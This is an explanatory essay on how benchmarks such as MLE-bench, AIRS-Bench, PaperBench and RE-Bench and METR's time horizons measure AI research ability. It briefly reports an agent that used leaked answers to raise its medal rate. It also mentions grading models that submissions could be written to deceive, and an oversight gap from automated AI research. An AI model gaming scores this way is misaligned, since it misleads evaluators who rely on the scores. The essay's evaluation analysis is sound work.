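# Automatically scored machine-learning engineering tasks as evidence about AI research capability

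## What AI research consists of and why its automation is tested

In an automatically scored machine-learning task, an AI system writes and runs code, usually to train or improve a model, and a program then measures how good the result is. Some tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Others are research-engineering problems with a time limit of several hours. AI companies and independent evaluators use such tasks to judge whether AI systems could take over the work of AI research. A score's value as evidence depends on how much of that work the task includes.

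### One small project from start to finish

Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its mistakes along with its results, trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that did well on standard tests of knowledge. A team member then applied supervised fine-tuning, a short second round of training on example instructions and answers that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The fine-tuned model followed instructions badly, although the same recipe had worked on two comparable models, Llama 3 and OLMo.

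Marin's *Experiment 950* reports that the team member then tried much higher learning rates in fine-tuning (the learning rate sets how large a step training takes each time it adjusts the parameters), and many of the problems went away. The team also fixed some bugs in the formatting of conversations. The model was now decent, and a team that only wanted a working product could have stopped there. This team still wanted to know why the problems had arisen, and it chose to spend computing time on that research question although it already had a remedy and no error message required further work.

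Marin had kept its learning rate high for most of training, on a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, while Llama and OLMo 2 had used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually. Marin's weights (its parameters) were also unusually large overall. These two facts suggested that the schedule might have made the weights large, and that large weights might have made the model hard to fine-tune, because a step of ordinary size would hardly change them.

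To test this, the team trained three models of 1.4 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of the same mix of data. One used WSD and another a cosine schedule, both with a high learning rate of 0.001. The third used a cosine schedule with a rate of 0.0003. The team then fine-tuned all three in the same way and scored them on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges answers to instructions. This design assumes that what happens in models small enough to train three times also happens at 8 billion parameters.

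The results clearly supported the first half of the hypothesis, with WSD giving the largest weights. All three models still finished with very similar loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the difference. The evidence for the second half is less clear. Over four runs, the WSD model averaged 0.57 out of 100 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.88 for the high-rate cosine model and 1.10 for the low-rate one. The WSD model beat the high-rate cosine model in one of the four runs. Marin calls the WSD scores significantly lower, which seems right relative to the low-rate model. But only the comparison with the high-rate model isolates the schedule, and that gap is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with four runs per model. The team also did not vary the size of the weights on its own, so some other effect of the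 schedule could be responsible for the lower scores.

Marin's conclusion was appropriately cautious. It relied partly on the earlier finding that a higher learning rate in fine-tuning helped, and it proposed a next step, a method that adapts the learning rate to the size of the weights. Many projects produce less. In Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, three trials of adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange each found no major improvement over the control. A filter for Stack Exchange text seemed to do better than the alternatives. Marin noted it as a loose end that someone should pursue, and researchers have to decide which of these are worth another month of work.

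The same problem had also prompted a search for its cause in the large model, and that search is a fair example of debugging in research. The team guessed that the learning rate was still too high when training ended, and lowered it to a tenth of its value over about 100 billion more tokens. The results were promising at first, but then the loss slowly rose. The team reset the optimizer (the procedure that computes each adjustment), then removed the term that keeps weights small, but neither helped. A second, gentler attempt failed in the same way. The team then tracked the size of the weights throughout the model and found that those in the last layer were growing out of control. A small penalty fixed this.

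### Engineering and judgement

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about how they spend their days and which parts of their work a machine might take over. The interviews were for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Their accounts fit a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, with reading and communication alongside. People move back and forth between the stages, and one loop can contain smaller ones. For example, a bug found while building an experiment calls for its own hypothesis and small experiment, as Marin's runaway layer did.

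The table shows Owen's more detailed breakdown next to the Marin work. The last column shows how easily the interviewees, taken together, thought AI could automate each part.

| Part of the work | Example from Marin | Mainly | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Asking why fine-tuning failed when a remedy existed | Judgement | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Settling on three small models and two questions | Judgement | Unclear |
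| Prototype engineering | Writing the code to train, fine-tune and test them | Engineering | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Fitting a much larger model onto fewer chips (a separate project) | Engineering | Unclear |
| Debugging | Finding the runaway layer | Engineering | Easier |
| Organising large runs | Coordinating two groups of chips for one training run | Engineering | Unclear |
| Monitoring runs | Noticing that the loss was creeping up | Engineering | Easier |
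| Analysing results | Deciding what twelve AlpacaEval scores mean | Judgement | Harder |

Research judgement is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments, reading ambiguous results and knowing when to stop, and it takes up few hours. Six of the eight said that planning and forming hypotheses matter a great deal, but their descriptions suggest that these get little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that a poor choice of topic dooms all the work that follows.

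All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation (coding and debugging). Two expected agents that would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two thought the effect on research would be modest. Coding automation has since advanced faster than most of them expected. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

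The order of events that the eight predicted has held up better than their timing, and other researchers share the distinction behind it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them separated having ideas from executing them, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two argued more specifically that producing many ideas is easy and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

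The split is less clean than the table suggests. Marin's debugging is in an engineering row, but deciding to track the weights was experimental design. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) draws on experience supervising more than twenty papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. It divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and distilling the findings, and describes how judgement is useful in all four. While exploring, a researcher must judge which anomalies deserve attention. While testing, they need an experiment whose outcome will distinguish between explanations, and while writing up, they need to judge which claims the evidence supports. Nanda adds that new researchers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis, when they do not yet know what to ask.

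The two kinds of work also depend on each other. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that automating the code would help much with new research, because researchers who write the code themselves see every decision it involves, and so understand the problem well enough to find out later what went wrong. Another said that if an AI system implements an idea and reports that the idea failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the system made a mistake.

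The share of working hours that automation saves is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. One interviewee thought that automating well-defined experiments would free 60% of their time. If the automated part then took no time and the other 40% took as long as before, the work would go 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because a trillion-token training run takes just as long no matter who wrote the code, and three of the eight interviewees named computing power as a possible bottleneck. It could also be larger if researchers used the freed hours to make better choices about what to run. Owen reports that one participant cautioned that the effect might be larger or smaller than any estimate in hours.

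### What a scored task is

Owen showed his interviewees two test tasks then under development. One is to take a working language model and its code, replace the model's ordinary attention with sparse attention, fine-tune the model and evaluate its performance. Attention is the part of the model that lets each token draw on the other tokens in a text, and sparse attention saves computation by using only some of those connections.

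An *agent* is a language model that runs code and uses tools over many steps to finish a task like this one. It would open the files, find the attention code, write a replacement, run it, read the error message and try again. Its *scaffold* is the software around the model that makes this possible by passing the model's commands to a computer, returning the output, storing notes on earlier steps and calling the model again. The *scorer* is the program that turns the agent's submission into a number without human judgement. Here a scorer might load the altered model, check that it skips the intended connections, and measure its prediction error on text the agent had no access to. A *scored task* is a problem whose goal and scorer are fixed before the agent starts.

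To interpret a prediction error of, say, 2.9, an evaluator needs a *human baseline*, the results of people who did the same task. For sparse attention, the evaluator would give skilled engineers the same code and chips and a set number of hours, then run the same scorer on their work.

Five of Owen's eight interviewees thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments of this sort would speed up AI research significantly. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the task was very close to that person's job. The other three expected little or no effect, and one estimated that such an agent would save hours or days in a project of several months. The two who were most pessimistic about automation in general also doubted that success on the test tasks would show that an agent could do the job, so an agent that did better on those tasks would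 not have resolved their doubts.

The second task, repairing a program with a known kind of error in its use of a graphics chip, drew a similar objection. Six of the eight thought an agent that could do this would help meaningfully. But three pointed out that a bug that produces an error message may be easier to fix than one that silently gives wrong results (as in Marin's creeping loss).

### Why anyone tests for it

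The main worry is that AI systems that do AI research would help build better AI systems, which would do the research better still, until progress outpaced anyone's ability to oversee it. Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research process needs and what it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code and decisions than people can review, and by leaving fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, for instance by freeing researchers' time for review or by supplying better monitoring tools. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample leans towards people who already took the idea seriously, since the recruiters searched for people who had written about "recursive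 self-improvement" and only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited agreed to talk. But the concern extends to leaders at the companies doing the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules, just as OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its research.

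Models are tested for research ability because several companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach some level of it. Until then, a company may rely on an *inability claim*, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do a certain thing. Here, the claim would be that a model cannot dangerously accelerate AI research because it cannot do enough of that research. Weak results on scored tasks are an obvious form of evidence to offer, but a model that fails one set of tasks may still be able to do the research.

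In the sparse attention work, someone else had already decided what to build and how to measure it. Marin's team had to decide that the fine-tuning problem was worth explaining, guess at a cause, design three training runs that might reveal it, and interpret twelve noisy scores. What can we infer about an agent's ability to do the second kind of work from its score on the first?

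## How competition and replication tasks are turned into scores

A score depends on what the scorer measures and what it treats as a good result. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, use different standards. MLE-bench uses the results of past human competitors, AIRS-Bench uses the best published result, and PaperBench uses a long checklist drawn from a study that the agent has to replicate.

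### MLE-bench: from competition to medal

In a typical Kaggle competition, entrants receive examples with answers, train a model on them, and submit its predictions for further examples whose answers only the organisers have. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions. The team, then at OpenAI, started with 5,673 completed competitions and cut the list to 586 by excluding community competitions, which go through less vetting.

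Engineers screened the competitions by hand, keeping only those with a description clear enough to work from, a metric that could run on a local computer, and medals that took skills that matter in modern machine learning to win. They then sorted the final 75 by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. The set has 22 competitions of low complexity (under two hours), 38 of medium complexity (two to ten hours) and 15 of high complexity (more than ten).

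Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. For most competitions, the team therefore held back part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. They confirmed that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. An agent's rank is still approximate, because the human entrants had more training data and faced different test examples.

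The agent receives the competition's description, the data, a computer with one graphics chip and, in the standard set-up, 24 hours. It must train a model and save the model's predictions in a single table. It may not fill in answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. A local server can check the table's format but gives no score. Human entrants could often make up to five scored submissions a day, whereas an agent has to estimate its own progress, for example by testing its model on training data it has set aside.

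The scorer computes the competition's metric on the agent's table and finds where the result would have placed on the final human leaderboard. Kaggle's medal rules, which MLE-bench copies, depend on how many teams entered:

| Human teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
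| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

A bronze medal requires beating 60% of the teams in a field of 50, but 90% in a field of 3,000. The sliding scale is meant to make a medal represent a similar achievement in any competition.

### One competition in numbers

One of the medium-complexity competitions, set by the oil company Statoil, asks for the probability that a satellite radar image shows an iceberg rather than a ship. Kaggle's entrants trained on 1,604 labelled images and made predictions for about 8,424 others. MLE-bench holds back 20% of the labelled images for testing, so an agent trains on about 1,283 and is scored on about 321.

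The metric is log loss. For each image, the scorer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, then averages these values over all images. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that answers 50% every time scores ln 2, or about 0.693. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 3,330 human teams for this competition. Gold medals therefore go to the top 16 teams (10 plus 6), silver down to about 166th place and bronze down to about 333rd. The team in 16th place had a log loss of 0.11374, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 89% every time.

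Suppose an agent's model scores 0.110, just good enough for gold. If it had given the correct answer a probability of only 1% on one more image, that image would have added about 4.6/321 = 0.014 to the average, and the model would have missed gold. A single result near a cut-off is therefore partly luck, although much of the luck averages out over 75 competitions.

Scoring against human results adjusts for difficulty. A gold medal in the iceberg competition requires closing 84% of the gap between an uninformed guess and a perfect score. In another competition, where entrants predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, gold requires closing only 10% of that gap, because people's preferences are hard to predict and the best human teams closed no more of it. A raw average of the two metrics would mean very little.

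Medals work badly where many human teams reached the same score. In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had a perfect 1.0 on the metric, which measures how well a model ranks images with a cactus above those without. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a submission scoring 0.99996 does better than 87.7% of the field but earns no medal.

### The headline figure and how it has moved

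MLE-bench's main result is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour. An attempt that ends without a valid table counts as a failure. The standard procedure is to run the agent at least three times on each competition. An agent that won 150 medals in 225 attempts would score 66.7%. Counting only the best attempt at each competition gives a higher number. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that the ScienceFlow agent won a medal in 70.2% of its attempts and at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%.

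The best result in 2024 was 16.9%. It came from OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions that writes many candidate programs and keeps improving the promising ones. Chan and colleagues also found that other scaffolds and repeated attempts changed the medal rate considerably. The best results of 2026 are more than four times as high:

| System | Date | Time per competition | Any medal | Gold | Above human median |
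|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with AIDE | October 2024 | 24 hours | 16.9% | 9.4% | 29.4% |
| Disarray (uses leaked answers) | February 2026 | 24 hours | 77.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, alternating | October 2026 | 6 hours | 78.2% | 53.8% | 90.7% |
| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 24 hours | 70.7% | 24.0% | 84.0% |
| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 48 hours | 76.0% | 25.3% | 84.0% |

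The 78.2% comes from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which two agents, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, took turns working on the same files. Each ran at most five experiments before the other took over with an empty memory. Claude Opus 5 alone reached 72.4%. The pair reached 73.3% when GPT-5.6-sol went first, so several points of the record may depend on the order of the models or on chance.

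Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, built an agent that keeps a list of what might be limiting its results and tests one suspected cause at a time. Its 76.0% rate comes from a single run through the 75 competitions. The alternating pair had achieved a higher rate a month earlier, although Chen, Peng and colleagues present 76.0% as the highest on the full benchmark.

Disarray's result should be discounted further because its developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked answers. In a few competitions, the files that agents receive reveal the answers. In one, agents predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the giver's username that reveals the outcome. The known faults listed in OpenAI's *mle bench*, the benchmark's public code and leaderboard, include four competitions with such leaks, which could raise a score by up to 4/75,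 or 5.3 percentage points. OpenAI marks entries whose developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked answers, but it has put off repairs until a second version so that existing entries stay comparable.

Small gaps between systems are also hard to interpret because the runs in the table used different chips and time limits, and some figures are averages while others come from single runs. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another agent, keeps its own single-run results apart from the public leaderboard for this reason. These effects are far too small to explain the increase of about 60 points since 2024.

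The headline figure also doesn't distinguish gold medals from lesser ones. The alternating pair and the 48-hour Pro² Agent are about two points apart on medals of any colour, but the pair won gold more than twice as often. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a similar issue with ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. The benchmark's ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when graded only on whether they beat the median human.

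The choice of summary statistic can reverse a ranking. *MLE-World* compared two methods on 17 of the MLE-bench competitions. The first won gold in 11.8% of attempts and the second in 5.9%, but the second finished 10.4 percentile points higher on average, partly because it produced a valid submission more often.

A medal rate of 78% means that in about four attempts out of five, the agent trained a model whose predictions would have earned a medal on the old human leaderboard. That is impressive, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions. But the agents can use methods and ready-made models that did not exist when many of the human entrants competed. The competitions also come with clean data and a chosen metric, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge AI research often lacks.

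### AIRS-Bench: distance from the best published result

Many Kaggle competitions are old, and few resemble what AI researchers publish. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) instead takes 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task has a problem, a dataset, a metric and the best score in the literature. In one, the agent predicts how closely related two sentences are in meaning, using the SICK dataset. The metric is the correlation between the model's ranking of the sentence pairs and the ranking from human ratings, and the best published value is 0.854. Other tasks involve molecules, mathematics, code and time-series forecasting.

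The agent gets no starting code. It has 24 hours on one powerful graphics chip to choose an approach, write the code, train a model and, in most tasks, submit a table of predictions. The scorer compares the predictions with answers the agent never sees.

The metrics differ from task to task, so the benchmark converts each result to a *normalised score*, a raw result rescaled between two reference points so that different tasks can share one average. The worst result that any agent obtained counts as 0, and the best published result counts as 1. Before rescaling, the formula transforms each raw result *s* by its distance from the best value that is theoretically possible:

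φ(s) = −log10|s − optimum|

normalised score = [φ(agent) − φ(worst agent)] / [φ(best published) − φ(worst agent)]

For example, a task might have an optimum of 1.0, a best published result of 0.95, a worst agent score of 0.50 and a score of 0.90 for the agent under test. The last three values are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.10 from the optimum, and these distances transform to 1.30, 0.30 and 1.00. The tested agent's normalised score is therefore (1.00 − 0.30)/(1.30 − 0.30) = 0.70. A linear scale would give (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89.

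Because of the logarithm, an agent's score rises by the same amount each time it halves the remaining error. In this example, moving from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.30 to the normalised score. This suits machine learning, where the last few points of accuracy are usually the hardest to gain. An agent that beats the published result scores above 1 (a raw result of 0.975 would give 1.30). The formula is undefined at the optimum, where it would require the logarithm of zero.

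The bottom of the scale depends on which other agents took part. If the worst of them had scored 0.80 instead of 0.50, the same raw score of 0.90 would be normalised to 0.50. Normalised scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same reference values.

In the original tests, agents beat the best published result on four tasks and failed to match it on the other sixteen. Those agents used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) later reached an average normalised score of 0.684 with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with public weights.

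The agent then proposed 15 candidate programs at each step, and the same model picked the most promising one before running anything. This raised the average to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before it chose raised the average to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra time against the agent, gave 0.748. Predictions that took little compute thus achieved a good part of the gain available from choosing better experiments. Choosing between experiments is part of research judgement, though here a fixed metric defined the right choice.

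An agent that averages 0.73 may not have got 73% of the way to the published result on every task, because invalid submissions count as 0. An average of 0.70, for example, could come from fourteen tasks at the published level and six complete failures, or from twenty tasks that each score 0.70, like the worked example. A score of 1 on a task means that the agent's model predicts about as well as the best published one on that dataset and metric. Lupidi and colleagues intend the tasks to cover the whole research process, from forming ideas to analysing experiments, but the scorer receives only the final result. A new idea and a well-tuned old method therefore get the same score if they predict equally well.

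### PaperBench: a replication in thousands of small checks

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can repeat a whole study. It uses 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference singled out in 2024. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments from scratch. It can use the internet but not the authors' code. Its submission must include a script that reproduces the results. The evaluators run this script on a fresh computer so that the agent cannot simply type in the expected numbers.

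No single metric covers a whole paper, so the team worked with an author of each paper to divide its replication into a tree of requirements. The whole replication is at the top, the paper's main contributions are on the next level, and each branch divides further until an expert could check an item in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail checks. Some test whether the code for a step looks correct, others whether the step ran, and others whether the outcome matches the paper. Each item is weighted by importance, and the score of every branch is the weighted average of the items below it.

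An agent can earn partial credit without replicating any finding. Suppose such a tree for Marin's experiment gives equal weight to its two findings: that one training schedule produces larger weights, and that models with larger weights are harder to fine-tune. Under each finding, correct code earns 1 point, a completed run 1 and a matching result 2. An agent writes correct code for both but completes only the first run, whose result does not match. It earns 2/4 on the first finding and 1/4 on the second, or 37.5% overall.

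The results suggest that agents earned much of their credit this way. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a reduced version that grades only the code. The agents' reproduction scripts were allowed up to 12 hours but ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is very short for repeating a paper's experiments.

Experts took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so a language model does the grading instead, for about $66 per submission. It grades each check separately and is given the paper, the tree and the most relevant files. On replications that people had also graded, it agreed with them on about 83% of checks, compared with 48% for random guessing. Over hundreds of checks, grades that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but they would not if the model consistently scored one style of code too high. Starace and colleagues call for tests with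 submissions written to deceive the model.

For a human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead in the early hours but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it sets the best of three people against an average of the model's runs, and because the humans could use AI assistants. Three papers are also too few to estimate the gap precisely.

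The highest score in the main test was 21.0%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both it and o1 date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what models in late 2026 can do. The human result still helps in interpreting new scores, because it shows that a competent researcher with a week or so to work would score below 100%. Even the original authors' code would probably score below 100%, since the team found that such code is often incomplete or has bugs.

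A high PaperBench score means that an agent wrote and ran code that satisfies most of a checklist, by weight, according to a grading model that is right about five times in six. This covers more of a research project than a table of predictions does, including building several experiments and getting them to work together. An agent that did well on the imagined Marin tree would have rebuilt the three training runs and the comparison between them, but it would have taken the hypothesis, the design and the expected result from the paper.

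## How research-engineering scores are compared with human experts

In PaperBench, the model led for the first several hours, and the human experts overtook it after about a day. Whether agents or people score higher can therefore depend on how long both work. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) makes working time part of the test. Wijk, Lin and colleagues released it in 2024 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. METR later combined RE-Bench's tasks with many others to produce a *time horizon*, which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of skilled human working time.

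### Seven problems with a visible score

RE-Bench has seven environments. Each gives the agent a computer with powerful graphics chips, a starting solution that works badly or slowly, and a number to improve. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with Neev Parikh of METR, groups them by what that number measures:

| Number to improve | Environments |
|---|---|
| Running time | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model; write a fast program for one calculation on a graphics chip |
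| Loss | Repair a damaged language model; predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones; build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations |
| Success rate | Train a small model to answer questions; write a scaffold that helps an older model solve programming problems |

The first environment is an ordinary performance-engineering task. The agent gets a working script that fine-tunes a model and must make it run faster without changing what it does. The agent might find that the chips sit idle while data loads, or that the script saves files more often than necessary. The scorer runs the new version and records how long it takes.

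The damaged model task is more of a puzzle. A language model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds a list of numbers for every token. METR shuffled this table, so the model gets a different token's numbers for each token it looks up. The scorer measures the model's loss on ordinary web text. An agent can train the model further in the hope that it relearns the table, or it can identify the damage and try to undo it. The second approach requires a diagnosis, as Marin's runaway layer did, but here the agent knows from the start that something is broken.

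In nearly all of RE-Bench's environments, the agent can check its score at any time, whereas agents in MLE-bench have to estimate their own progress. An RE-Bench agent can therefore make a change, run the scorer, and keep the change if the score improves, which favors anyone who can try many ideas per hour.

The raw numbers are in seconds, units of loss and percentages, so RE-Bench rescales them:

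normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting solution scores 0. The reference solution, a strong answer that the benchmark's makers prepared, scores 1. For running times, the formula uses logarithms, as AIRS-Bench does. If the starting solution took 300 seconds and the reference solution took 100, an agent that reached 150 seconds would score ln(300/150)/ln(300/100) = 0.63, and one that reached 50 seconds would score 1.63.

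Both ends of this scale are fixed in advance, unlike in AIRS-Bench, so adding a very weak agent doesn't change any other score. The top of the scale still depends on how much effort went into each reference solution, so a score of 0.8 in one environment may be harder to get than 1.1 in another.

### Experts and agents against the clock

Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and failed to improve on the starting solution in the other 13 or so. In 24%, or about 17 attempts, the expert matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1. A score of 1 is therefore a strong result for an expert working for eight hours. Each environment had only about ten human attempts, so its average human score is a rough estimate.

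Wijk, Lin and colleagues then compared the experts with agents built on the best models of late 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. They gave both sides the same total number of hours per environment. Each side could split its hours across several attempts and keep the best result.

| Total time per environment | Who scored higher | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best agents | About 4 times the experts' score |
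| 8 hours | Experts | Narrowly |
| 32 hours | Experts | About twice the best agents' score |

The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person and knew the standard techniques. One agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. A person needs much of the first two hours to read the code and get an experiment running, so the average human score at that point is close to zero. The agents' score was four times as high but still fairly low.

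With more time, the experts improved faster than the agents. They learned from their first experiments and built on what had worked. The agents often held on to a wrong assumption, reacted badly to surprising results, or failed to build on progress they had already made. They did better when they divided a long time budget into many short attempts, because they gained little from a fifth or sixth hour on the same problem.

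The 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different people, rather than one expert's work over 32 hours. Taking the best of four raises the score a lot when the attempts come from people with different ideas. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of matching the reference, the best of four would match it 1 − 0.76⁴ = 67% of the time. Repeated runs of one agent gain less if the agent makes the same mistake each time. The twofold human lead therefore reflects both how well individual experts used their eight hours and how much the experts differed from one another.

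In early 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, on six of the environments. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put the model level with a human expert at the 28th percentile. A year later, the best models had nearly saturated the benchmark. METR now sets a pass mark for each environment so that it can count successes, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates the results from METR's published logs. In evaluations between September 2025 and February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 45% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%.

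A pass rate of 97% leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. The continuous scores could separate models above the pass mark, but seven problems are still a small sample. The 2024 finding that people overtake models at longer time limits does not apply to models that pass nearly every time.

METR has also begun to measure how much a newer model helps a person do the same type of work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a fine-tuning script in eight hours of active work. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and everyone had one of the two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

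### From success rates to a time horizon

A benchmark made up only of day-long tasks will be too hard for weak models and, later, too easy for strong ones. METR therefore assembled tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and looked for the length at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

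The tasks come from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from a set of short software problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Every task has clear instructions and a scorer. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, typically about four per task, to do it while being timed. They have around five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, where an ordinary average would give five. This procedure fails when too few people succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR uses an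 expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of the tasks.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the task's length lowers the quantity inside σ by β.

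Take an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, and give it a task that takes people 16 hours. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the formula gives σ(0.6 × (2 − 4)) = σ(−1.2), or 23%. The same agent's chances at other lengths are:

| Time the task takes people | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
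| 64 hours | 8% |

An agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a four-hour 50% horizon fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes some that take people more than a working week. Someone who needs reliable work would want a higher success threshold, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the threshold rises. This agent's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be a little over one minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks.

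The curve describes averages over tasks, and the agent's chances on a particular task may be very different from the average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance of success partly depends on which tasks the agent gets.

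The hours in a horizon also measure difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

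The professionals METR compares models with are competent but new to the task, like a freelancer or a person in the first week of a job. A researcher who has worked on the same code for a year may need far less time. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert takes, and a model with an eight-hour horizon should not be expected to replace a day of that researcher's work.

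### From minutes to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Later measurements rose quickly:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | March 2025 | 35 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
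| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

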